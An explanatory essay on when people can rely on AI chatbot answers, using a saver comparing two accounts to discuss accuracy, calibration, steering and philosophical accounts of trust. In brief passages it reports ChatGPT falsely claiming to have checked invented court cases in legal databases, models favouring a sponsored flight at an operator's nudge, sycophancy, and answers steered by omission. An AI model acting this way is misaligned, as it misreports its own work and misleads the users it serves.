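# Reliability and trust in AI answers: when a user can rely on what a language model says

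## What relying on an AI answer involves

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people use a language model through a chat window. People now ask them questions, including questions about money, that they would once have taken to a search engine, a reference book or an adviser. *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* (Jenkin, 2026), an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, cites a Lloyds Bank study that found 53% of UK adults use AI tools to help with their savings.

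Whether someone can rely on an answer depends on how likely it is to be right and whether it serves the person who asked. Suppose a saver with a lump sum to put away for several years asks an assistant which of two savings accounts suits them better. Account A advertises the higher rate, but part of that rate is a bonus that ends after the first year. Account B's rate starts a little lower and does not change. B earns more over the time the saver plans to keep the money there, but the saver does not know that.

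### How an answer comes about

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, describes this stage, called pre-training, as exposing the model to billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. The result is a base model, which can continue a text plausibly but has not yet been trained to treat a question as a request for an answer.

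Developers train the model further, first by showing it instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early assistant model, learned from roughly 13,000 such demonstrations, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and modern systems often use millions. People then rank several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. For tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics or computer code, developers can reward correctness directly. Choosing a savings account for a particular person has no such result, so the training signal is mostly what human raters preferred, and raters can prefer a response that is not true. Training can also reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

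The user interacts with a system built around one or more models. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. That access matters a good deal for questions about savings rates. OpenAI told Jenkin that its models' responses leave out events after the training data ends unless the system uses tools such as web search. With search on, the answer can use current pages, and its quality then depends on which pages the search finds.

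The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system makes a weighted random choice among them. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this choice. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be chosen. For example, if two candidates have probabilities of 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 88% and 12% at a temperature of 0.5. Each choice then constrains the ones after it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a paper in the philosophy of language, points out that the same question can therefore get contradictory answers on different occasions, even when the context hasn't changed.

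A single answer is one of a range of answers that the system might have given. When Jenkin put the same savings question to ChatGPT on several occasions, both the information and the sources differed each time. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable token, should remove this variation, but in practice some remains. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, produced distinct outputs in roughly a quarter of runs at temperature zero, and at 0.7 the wording differed in almost every run. (Different wording need not mean a different answer, and these are older models.) Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change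 a sum: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. The number of requests that a server handles together can change that order, and even a tiny difference can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally probable.

How far a user can rely on an answer also depends on whether the model writes out any reasoning first. In an essay from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, the AI researcher Owain Evans argues that a model that answers at once has usually not weighed the evidence. Its answer derives from training documents that bear on the question and resemble the sources that led to truthful answers in later training. For example, GPT-3.5 immediately rejects the suggestion that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and Evans is confident that it does so without evaluating the proof. It may offer an argument afterwards if asked, but that argument did not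 cause the answer. Evans does not consider this parroting. He compares it to a weighted vote over many human answers, which can outperform most individual non-experts but fails when nearly all the human answers are poor.

Such a vote may have gone wrong in Jenkin's test. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which repays UK depositors when a bank fails, raised its limit from £85,000 to £120,000 on 1 December 2025. In March 2026 ChatGPT twice gave Jenkin the old figure, and it gave the new one only after he told it to reveal its source. The cause may be that years of documents give the old limit and only a few months' worth give the new one. Jenkin blames out-of-date websites, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which explanation is right.

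According to Evans, when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the steps are more likely to determine the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted each line of the riddle to fit that answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans.

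Evans ran no new experiments and marked some of his claims as speculative, but later experiments partly support him. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning, and compared them with a second model that could read only the text written so far. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the classifiers could predict the answer early on, well before the second model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the classifiers and the second model both started near chance and improved together, as one would expect if the model were working out its answer in the written steps. This difference between the two kinds of question was large for one of their two main models, DeepSeek-R1, and smaller for the other, GPT-OSS. In *Beyond the Commitment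 Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, and that the remaining steps don't change its probability.

Smaller models show a similar split. In *MicroLens* (2026), researchers could read the answer inside Gemma-3-4B before any reasoning for about nine in ten of the fact questions it answered correctly, but for only 5–7% of puzzles about putting objects in order. They did not test whether the model used that early answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) ran such a test on other models and found that altering the internal activity that predicted the answer often flipped the answer.

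A model's written reasoning probably affects its answer more when a question needs several steps. When a question only needs recall, the model may have determined the answer before writing the reasoning, even though the reasoning appears first. In the saver's case, the model can recall or look up the current rate on account A, but it has to calculate the interest that each account earns over several years, so the written steps are more likely to have produced that result.

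### Reliance, trust, accuracy, calibration and alignment

Relying on an AI answer means acting on it, or forming a belief from it, assuming it is right. A saver who opens a bank account because the assistant recommended it is relying on the answer, while one who first reads the bank's terms is so far using the answer only as a lead.

Trust is reliance on a source without checking the particular answer; between people, it also includes an expectation of honesty or goodwill. Researchers who study how people use computers often separate trust from reliance instead. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) follows an older definition by Lee and See, in which trust is an attitude, a broad impression of a system, and reliance is a behaviour that varies from case to case. The same paper cites some evidence for this distinction, from experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty changed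 how much people relied on a system but not how much they trusted it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people also rely on systems they do not greatly trust, to save time or effort.

A user overrelies on an AI by accepting wrong answers and underrelies by rejecting right ones. To avoid both, they have to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well most of the time, but they are only complying, so they do not meet this definition. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) likewise argue that a user may accept a correct output because they examined the evidence or because the interface encouraged them to, and that counting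 correct acceptances cannot distinguish the two.

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers to a stated kind of question that are correct. The kind must be stated because accuracy can differ greatly between similar kinds of question. In Jenkin's test, ChatGPT's general advice (splitting the money and using the tax-free allowance first) was mostly sound, but only one of the typical rates it listed, the one for regular savings accounts, agreed with the market data. One writer's session with the free version is too little evidence to calculate a percentage for either kind of question, but it suggests that a single accuracy figure for ChatGPT would be of little use to a saver.

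Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A system can be well calibrated even if it is inaccurate. If it is right half the time and states 50% confidence in every answer, the user at least knows that each answer is as likely to be wrong as right.

Alignment has several meanings. In AI research it often means fit with a developer's intentions or with human values. *From Tokens To Agents* uses it for fit with human preferences, which in practice means the preferences of the people who ranked responses during training. Here it means how far the user's interests shape the answer, rather than someone else's interests or the system's own aims. The closest human equivalent is a fiduciary, such as a doctor who must act in the patient's best interest and disclose any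 financial stake in a treatment. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that standard for conversational agents because an assistant could otherwise put an advertiser ahead of the user without the user's knowledge.

These senses can conflict. An assistant that follows its operator's instruction to favour a partner bank does what the operator intends but fails the saver. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. An answer can also fail the user through sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy. Occasionally the conflict is obvious. Schneier on Security's *Can You Trust AI?* (2023) describes Amazon's assistant Alexa pleading ignorance on whether Amazon is a monopoly, but adds that it is usually less clear whom a system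 serves.

### Four answers to the saver's question

Accuracy and alignment can fail separately. A single answer is accurate if every factual statement in it is true, and steered if some interest other than the saver's has shaped it.

| | Aligned with the saver's interests | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The answer gives both rates correctly, includes the end of A's bonus, and recommends B. | The answer gives A's current rate correctly, adds that it is higher than B's today, leaves out the end of the bonus, and recommends A. |
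| Wrong | The answer compares the accounts on the saver's behalf but uses an outdated, lower rate for B, and so recommends A. | The answer presents A's bonus rate as permanent, to the benefit of A's bank, and recommends A. |

Three of these answers end in the same recommendation, and the saver sees only the recommendation and the reasons that come with it.

The aligned but wrong answer is the easiest of the three to catch. ChatGPT told Jenkin that Marcus, a savings brand of Goldman Sachs, paid 4.5% when it actually paid 3.75%. Nothing Jenkin reports suggests that anyone stood to gain from the mistake, and checking the bank's website would have exposed it. A saver can catch the wrong and steered answer the same way, since it also contains a false statement that can be looked up.

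The accurate but steered answer contains no false statements, so checking each statement finds nothing wrong. A does pay the rate in the answer, and that rate is higher than B's today. But the answer leaves out that A's rate is about to fall. To notice the omission, the saver would have to know this already, and would then hardly have needed to ask. The recommendation is bad advice, but a fact-checker can't look up which account suits this particular person in a reference work. If the question is more open, such as which account is best, the answer can leave out the better account entirely.

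Other defences against error do not help much either. The linked sources confirm the true statements. Asking again may expose random variation between runs, but a standing instruction from the operator would be present in every run. This answer would also get a perfect score on a test of the system's factual statements.

Jenkin found the same gap in an answer from ChatGPT. It suggested a Chase account and correctly gave the rate as 4.5%, but did not mention that 2.25 percentage points of this were a temporary bonus or that the saver would also have to open a current account. Jenkin does not suggest that anyone paid for the omission, and ordinary error is enough to explain it. A saver reading the answer could not have told whether the omission was paid for or a mistake.

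### The order of the judgement

The saver considers accuracy first, because they can estimate it from the kind of question before reading the answer. A system that is not searching the web is unlikely to get today's interest rates right, for example. The answer's stated confidence, reasoning and citations may then raise or lower that estimate. Next, the saver considers who gains if they open account A, and what an adviser with no stake in the matter would have added. They can then decide whether to act on the answer, check it or set it aside, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Checking comes last because it takes effort, and the earlier steps show where to direct that effort. The saver would look up a rate if they doubted the answer's accuracy, or look for what it left out if they doubted whose interests it served.

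## Judging human informants and what carries over to AI

A saver who asked a friend in banking about the two accounts would also have to decide whether to believe the answer. People make such decisions constantly and have habits for it. Some of these habits work for judging a language model's answers, and some need adjusting. Others do harm because they make an answer more convincing without making it more likely to be right.

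### Competence, sincerity and dependence on others

Philosophers call it testimony when someone learns something by being told it. On the standard view, which Miranda Fricker states in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), a trustworthy informant knows the answer (competence) and says what they believe (sincerity). In *On trusting chatbots*, P. D. Magnus gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. Magnus believes the student straight away, assuming that they know where they are from and are not making it up.

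Competence corresponds closely to accuracy. Sincerity corresponds only loosely to alignment, because a sincere informant can still serve someone else's interests. The friend may honestly recommend account A because the bank that trained them thinks highly of bonus rates. (Philosophers dispute whether a language model can be sincere at all, but it can certainly give an answer that serves somebody other than the user.)

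These conditions matter because people cannot check most of what they believe. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. If one person has good evidence for a claim, and a second person has good reason to think the first has done the necessary inquiry, then the second also has good reason to believe the claim, even if they could not follow the evidence. Hardwig thinks that people who insisted on working everything out themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

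Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then divided up the data, and one group spent about 60 person-years analysing its third. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

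Relying on an informant is therefore nothing to be ashamed of, but Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the friend read about account B on a comparison website, and the website took the rate from the bank, the chain meets this condition. An assistant that searches the web can produce a similar chain, and the saver can follow the links. When an assistant answers from its training alone, the saver usually can't tell where the chain ends or how old the information is.

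Hardwig also allows a layperson to reject an expert's word if the expert has a stake in the matter, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments, than to a layperson, who often has little else to judge by.

### Choosing between experts

Suppose the saver consults two advisers who disagree. Hardwig later described a layperson's trust in experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice can often find evidence about which expert to believe. He listed five kinds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

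Novices can rarely judge the arguments directly, because they lack the specialist knowledge to assess the premises. But they may notice that one adviser answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman considers a quick and smooth delivery a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too.

Agreement among people counts as evidence only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Followers who believe whatever their guru believes add no support to his word, however many there are. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, because a degree or a licence means that established experts found the holder competent.

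Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Among reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. It's possible that none of the researchers lied, since an interest can distort an honest opinion. Outsiders have the most trouble judging experts when a whole field shares a bias, because the experts will then agree with one another.

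Goldman thinks that track record may be the best evidence of all. Novices can often judge it without expertise of their own, because many claims become easy to check later. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to tell. Similarly, a saver who cannot work out which account will earn more over five years can compare the balances at the end. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things, when many answers were possible, is probably not guessing. Goldman extends this inference to people whom a proven expert has trained.

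These tests take some skill, since a saver has to know a little about finance to tell a demanding qualification from a worthless one. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that the tests are even harder to apply to a language model. They considered ChatGPT and Google's Bard as they were in 2023. ChatGPT had a record of sorts, since it had passed legal and medical exams. But its accuracy might hold only for subjects that its training data covered well, and the developers did not disclose exactly what that data was. This secrecy also made it hard to look for biases. Experts could not vouch for the system as they can for most instruments, because nobody understood it well enough to explain why a particular prompt led to a particular answer. A specialist could still check an individual answer in their own field.

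This affects evidence from track records least. Goldman's novice needs to know only how often an expert's answers turn out to be right, not how the expert reaches them. People can also find out how often a machine's answers are right.

In his philosophy master's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) is more optimistic and proposes reasoning about an AI as if it were a human informant. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse for when this is safe. The person and the AI must share some observable features, such as a record of past answers. Those features must be what makes the test work for people. And there must be no known difference between the person and the AI that would stop the test from working for the AI. Bell concludes that consensus, track record and evidence of bias remain good tests for choosing between AI systems, because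 they help show whether a source is likely to be correct, and an AI's lack of sincerity does not change that.

Magnus's objections to chatbots can be read as claims that some difference does break the connection. He lists five methods that people use to judge what they read online: the authority of the source, a plausible style, plausible content, checking the source against what they already know, and sampling several sources. He argues that chatbots frustrate most of them. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, which could not search the web, so some of his objections apply to current chatbots better than others do.

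### Authority

People believe an established newspaper or a known specialist more readily than a stranger. Magnus denies that a chatbot could ever have this kind of authority, arguing that it produces text without regard for its truth, so even its correct statements are "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. In Magnus's view, a chatbot has a model of what people write but no independent connection to the world they write about.

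Magnus considers an objection based on an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on records of Othello games and found strong evidence that it had an internal representation of the board. He replies that this model was trained only on Othello games. A chatbot has also been trained on the history of the game and on essays about Shakespeare's *Othello*, and any of this can affect the move it suggests.

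In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, although it had no way to consult any.

But indifference to truth cannot be the whole problem. Magnus himself believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and the website has no concern for truth either. It presumably draws on the shop's stock records, and that connection makes it worth believing.

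Chatbots have acquired some connections of this kind since. Where developers reward correct results directly, as in mathematics, the truth does shape the answers. Magnus's objection keeps more of its force for questions like the saver's, which have no checkable result. An assistant with web search can also consult a bank's own page, in which case the page has the authority and the saver should judge the page. (Bard could already search in 2023, and sometimes gave references when it did.)

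Search doesn't turn the assistant itself into an authority, as the shifting sources and the outdated deposit protection limit in Jenkin's 2026 test show.

### Plausible style

Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish fluency in a subject's language from the ability to contribute to the subject. Magnus points out that the two tend to go together in people, because it is hard to pick up the language without learning some of the content. A language model learns to write like an expert from examples of expert prose, and it can do so whether or not what it writes is true.

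Heersmink and colleagues asked Bard for a short essay, with references, on the extended mind thesis, the idea that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind. Bard cited a 2012 book by J. Sutton and P. Levy. The book does not exist, but a John Sutton and a Neil Levy have both written on the subject. A specialist would recognize the reference as false almost immediately, but a newcomer would probably find it reassuring.

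This objection still holds up well. Search and written reasoning may make an answer more accurate, but they don't make a wrong answer sound wrong. ChatGPT gave Jenkin the wrong rate for Marcus, and it read no worse than the correct one would have. Goldman considered smoothness a poor guide to human expertise, and it is almost useless for judging a chatbot.

### Plausible content

People also consider whether the claim is believable. A wild claim counts against a human informant, and a plausible one that the informant sincerely asserts may be good enough when little is at stake.

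Magnus thinks rejecting wild claims is the only way of judging human informants that still works with a chatbot. He asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label from the philosophy of science, and in one exchange he got the answer that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can see that two of those names must be wrong.

He argues that accepting a chatbot's claim because it is plausible does not work, since a chatbot can word a guess exactly like a fact, while people usually indicate which one they are giving. This difference may be a matter of degree, as Heersmink and colleagues mention early evidence that developers can train models to recognise their own false statements. Still, a user cannot tell from a plausible sentence alone how well supported it is.

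Even rejecting implausible claims catches only the mistakes a user can recognise. In March 2023 ChatGPT told one of Heersmink's team that Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815, which is absurd only to someone who knows roughly when Leonardo lived. Magnus notes that developers may correct a glaring error after it draws public ridicule. If they do, the errors that remain will tend to be believable. ChatGPT's wrong rate for Marcus, for example, was believable because Chase was advertising exactly that rate.

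### Checking a source against what one already knows

Someone who knows part of a subject can test a source by asking about that part first, then believe it on the rest if the answers are right. Magnus calls this calibration, but "spot-checking" is a better name here because calibration already means the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Spot-checking works with people because an informant's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the questioner's does.

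When Magnus began a conversation by asking ChatGPT about the obscure James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it answered that it had no information, which was reasonable, since only a handful of papers use the label. He then approached the thesis through a related and much-discussed topic, the argument from inductive risk, which says roughly that scientists must consider how bad a mistake would be when they decide how much evidence is enough. ChatGPT's answer on inductive risk could be pretty good. But when he asked how inductive risk related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. Sometimes it credited the thesis to people named James, Rudner and Douglas, which would sound right to anybody who didn't know better.

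A person who knew about inductive risk and wanted to learn about the thesis would have checked ChatGPT on inductive risk, been satisfied, and then believed something false. The good answer was little evidence that the next one would be right, presumably because the training text contained much about inductive risk and almost nothing about the thesis. The check also contributed to the error, because ChatGPT generates each reply from the whole conversation so far, and the earlier exchange primed it to invent an answer to a question it had declined when asked without that exchange.

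Magnus reports that the example worked on ChatGPT 3.5 from its release until the end of 2023, although the wording varied. An assistant with web search might now find the few papers that use the label, so the example may no longer work. Jenkin's test still showed the underlying problem, since ChatGPT did much better on general advice than on rates. A saver who tested ChatGPT on what they already knew about tax-free allowances would have trusted its rates too much.

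Testing more carefully avoids some of these problems. The test question needs to be of the same kind as the real one, so a saver who wants to rely on an assistant for interest rates could ask it for the current rate on an account they already hold. Asking the real question in a new conversation then prevents the test from influencing the answer.

### Asking several sources

A patient who is unsure about a diagnosis can see another doctor, but Magnus thinks asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the user little better off than asking once. Consulting more traditional sources as well would help, but he wonders why anyone who does that would bother with the chatbot. He also expects most people won't check, just as most stopped checking what they read online against older media.

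He is right that agreement between chatbots is weak evidence. They may have trained on the same text, as ChatGPT and Bard both did with Wikipedia, and their searches may find the same page, so they can resemble the guru's followers. But disagreement is more useful than he allows. If an assistant gives two different rates for one account on the same day, the saver has learned by asking twice that at least one of them is wrong.

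One answer to his question about why anyone would bother is that finding the right source is often harder than reading it. An assistant that mentions bonus periods and links to each bank's terms spares the saver some work, even if they read the terms themselves and ignore its recommendation.

### Why one good answer says little about the next

Spot-checking, credentials and track records all depend on generalising from answers someone has seen to the answers they are about to rely on. This is usually safe with people, because those who are competent in one area tend to be competent in related ones. An adviser who can explain tax-free allowances has probably worked with savings products for years and will know about bonus rates too.

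People also generalise about language models. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes this with a "human generalization function", which represents how seeing a model answer one question changes a person's belief that it will answer another correctly. Such a function could arise if the person has beliefs about how the two answers are related and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

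An example with invented numbers shows how much those beliefs matter. Suppose the saver thinks an adviser has a 50% chance of being knowledgeable. A knowledgeable adviser would get each of two questions right 90% of the time, and an ignorant one 30% of the time, so at first the chance of a correct answer to each question is 60%. After one correct answer, the probability that the adviser is knowledgeable rises to 0.45/0.60, or 75%, and the chance of a correct answer to the other question rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is also 75%. Now suppose the saver reasons the same way about an assistant whose success on one question is unrelated to its success on the other. The chance of a second correct answer is still 60%, so the saver's estimate is 15 percentage points too high.

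The same paper describes two hypothetical models. The first can answer only a limited set of questions. The second can answer those and questions about multivariable calculus, but not about single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. The second model is more capable, but anyone who sees it solve a multivariable problem will be tempted to give it single-variable problems too, and it will get them wrong. People are less likely to make this mistake with the first model. How well a model performs in practice therefore depends partly on whether its abilities go together in the way people expect.

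Experiments have found differences between how people and models generalise. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave people and several GPT models puzzles about analogies between strings of letters. The puzzles used the normal alphabet, shuffled alphabets or symbols in place of letters. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, and significantly better than every GPT model. (Each human average on these puzzles came from at least 268 samples.) A person who has understood such a puzzle can evidently apply the idea to an unfamiliar alphabet. But people's accuracy fell sharply on somewhat harder puzzles with symbols, and on the hardest puzzles both people and models did poorly with every alphabet.

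Those GPT models are now old, but *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) also found a contrast. In its experiments, language models consistently did worse with passive sentences than with active ones. The paper presents this as evidence that quite different generalisations are natural to people and to models. The task was a narrow linguistic one, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an assistant will give a saver the wrong interest rate. They are a reason to be careful with spot-checks, because even a change in the form of a sentence can affect how a model performs.

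Uneven competence can also make people too sceptical. Heersmink and colleagues observe that a user who notices one false answer from a chatbot may start to doubt its other answers. That would be sensible with a human adviser, but a chatbot's silly mistake about a painting may have little bearing on whether it can explain how compound interest works.

This difference causes the most trouble for Bell's proposal. He treats a person's competence in a domain as the counterpart of an AI's reliability in that domain, which is fair if the domain is narrow enough. Savings is a single domain for a human adviser, but in Jenkin's test ChatGPT's reliability differed between general savings advice and current savings rates, as if they were two domains.

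### What stands behind a human answer

A human adviser who gives bad advice can lose clients or a licence, or be sued, and even the friend in banking would be embarrassed. People rely on these consequences when they assume that a professional has taken care. Bell lists vulnerability to the consequences of a mistake among the human features that have no counterpart in an AI.

The company behind an assistant does have a reputation, but it depends on the product's performance across a vast number of conversations, and one saver's lost interest payments are unlikely to affect it. Responsibility can also fall on the user, as when a judge fined lawyers who had relied on court cases that ChatGPT invented. A saver therefore has little reason to assume that anyone took particular care over the answer they received.

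An adviser is also the same person from one year to the next, so experience with them accumulates. Magnus describes chatbots as moving targets, because developers can retrain or adjust them between uses without changing the name. By July 2023, ChatGPT's date for the *Mona Lisa* had changed from 1815 to 1502. The new date was more accurate, but a user could not tell whether ChatGPT had improved on dates in general or only on this one. Goldman's inference from a proven expert to the people they trained is shaky here too, because a new version may be better overall but worse at the kind of question a particular user asks.

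A model's track record is easier to check than a person's. Goldman notes that a juror cannot look up an expert witness's record. Testers can ask one version of a model thousands of questions and publish the results, which no human adviser would agree to.

Magnus ends with a rule he adapts from Collins: nobody should trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. This version's record of being right many times about this kind of question is a much better reason than its expert tone, which does not satisfy the rule. The table applies the same standard to the other habits.

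| Habit | With an AI answer | Why, or what to change |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting claims that are obviously wrong | Carries over | It catches only errors that the user can recognise. |
| Working through an argument whose steps one can check | Carries over | The arithmetic of compound interest is the same whoever presents it. |
| Believing an authoritative source | Carries over with changes | Judge the page that the answer draws on, and read it. |
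| Looking at credentials | Carries over with changes | An exam result is evidence about the kinds of question in the exam. |
| Looking at track record | Carries over with changes | The record should come from the same version and the same kind of question. |
| Spot-checking against what one knows | Carries over with changes | Test the same kind of question, then ask the real one in a new conversation. |
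| Asking several sources | Carries over with changes | Disagreement reveals an error, but agreement between chatbots adds little. |
| Asking what the speaker stands to gain | Carries over with changes | Consider the developer, the operator and the owners of the cited pages. |
| Trusting a fluent, expert style | Fails | The style is the same when the answer is wrong. |
| Accepting a claim because it is plausible and the source asserts it | Fails | A chatbot can word a guess exactly like a fact. |
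| Assuming competence in neighbouring topics | Fails | A model's strengths can be uneven in ways that people do not expect. |
| Assuming care because a mistake would be costly to the speaker | Fails | The model loses nothing, and the company is unlikely to notice one bad answer. |

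## Whether a usually accurate source deserves trust

Suppose testers found that an assistant answers 99% of questions about savings accounts correctly. By Magnus's rule, a saver would have a good reason to rely on it. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that such systems are usually accurate but argues that they do not deserve trust as sources of information. He holds that someone who believes a true answer only because an AI gave it does not know that it is true.

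He argues that generative AI does not deserve trust either as a person or as an object. A person who gives information deserves trust only if they believe what they say, and generative AI has no beliefs. An object deserves trust only if it could not easily fail, and generative AI can easily fail. He also argues that trusting generative AI does not lead to knowledge, because knowledge requires a source that could not easily have been wrong.

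### Trust in persons and trust in objects

A skydiver relies on a parachute to open, and a customer relies on a tax adviser to do a careful job, but Pritchard thinks that trusting the adviser involves more than relying on him. If the adviser is slapdash but his boss regularly audits his work, the customer can rely on him without trusting him. An adviser who lets down a customer who trusted him has also betrayed that customer, while a faulty device only disappoints its user.

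Trust in objects seems the obvious kind to apply to an AI system, since it is a piece of technology. Pritchard also considers trust in people, because chatbots answer much as a knowledgeable person would, and many people trust them as they would trust such a person.

Philosophers disagree about what trust in a person requires beyond reliance. Some say goodwill, and others say a commitment to do the thing in question. Pritchard doesn't need to settle this to propose a minimal condition for informants, that they present what they believe to be true. A liar who tells the truth by accident fails it. He thinks trust normally demands more. In his example, a car salesman sees that a customer is badly mistaken about a car and keeps quiet. The salesman may not have said anything false, but a customer who trusted him would feel betrayed.

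Pritchard argues that generative AI cannot meet even the minimal condition because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the words it produces. In this respect it is more like a thermometer than like a liar, who understands what he is saying. People who trust it as they would a friend are subject to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute humanlike thought to humanlike output, named after an early chatbot.

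Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree about understanding. Bell also assumes that current systems lack mental states but notes that functionalist theories, which define a mental state by the role it plays, might allow an AI to have them. Another argument for Pritchard's conclusion does not depend on what happens inside a model. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a common view that trust, as opposed to reliance, is possible only between agents who are accountable for their actions. Nobody can hold a model to account, so on this view users cannot trust one, even if it has mental states.

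### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

Pritchard illustrates the belief condition with a case that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey had used for another purpose. *Learning from Words*, Philosophy Now's review of Lackey's book, describes a creationist teacher called Stella who considers it her duty to teach whatever the evidence best supports. After some research, she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, but her pupils do, because she said it. Lackey concludes that the pupils know it, because they learn from Stella's statements, which are reliable even though her beliefs about evolution are not.

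Pritchard imagines a pupil who gave up the creationist beliefs they were raised with because of these lessons, and who later finds out the teacher was only giving the official line. He expects the pupil to feel betrayed, even though the lessons were accurate. But he also says the pupils can and should rely on what she taught them.

These verdicts are compatible, since Lackey asks whether the pupils gained knowledge and Pritchard asks whether the teacher deserved their trust. Together they imply that the belief condition shows at most that a source without beliefs doesn't deserve the trust people give to a friend. People can still learn from such a source. A saver who wants to know what account B pays has reason to care whether the assistant's answer could easily have been wrong, but little reason to care whether the assistant believes it.

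Critics of Lackey's example reply that Stella learned about human evolution from somebody who does know about it. A language model's answer does not always come from such a person, since the model may invent a rate or a book. Stella's sense of duty kept her lessons tied to the evidence, and something else has to keep a model's answers tied to it.

### Reliable and safe

Philosophers call a source safe if it could not easily have given a false answer. (This sense of "safe" is unrelated to AI safety.) Pritchard explains the idea with a thrill seeker hanging off the side of a penthouse, who may well survive but would die if they lost their grip. Someone watching television inside the penthouse is safe, because no such small change would kill them.

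Pritchard uses "reliable" to mean only that a source has a high probability of success. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump because of a design flaw. It is reliable in this sense, but he thinks nobody should trust it, because it could so easily fail. He thinks this is why parachutes have a backup. If the main one fails, the backup opens, so a jump cannot easily end with no open parachute.

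This example does not clearly separate safety from probability. A 1% chance of death is a good reason not to jump, whatever causes it. A skydiver who cared only about probability would want the backup just as much, because it improves the odds. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in 10,000.

In Pritchard's lottery example, someone who concludes from the long odds of a national lottery that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right. Pritchard says that they still do not know it, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the newspaper takes great care to print the right numbers. If, to use invented figures, one ticket in ten million wins and the newspaper misprints one result in a million, going by the odds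 would lead to fewer mistakes than going by the newspaper. It would still be strange to say that anyone knew the result from the odds alone.

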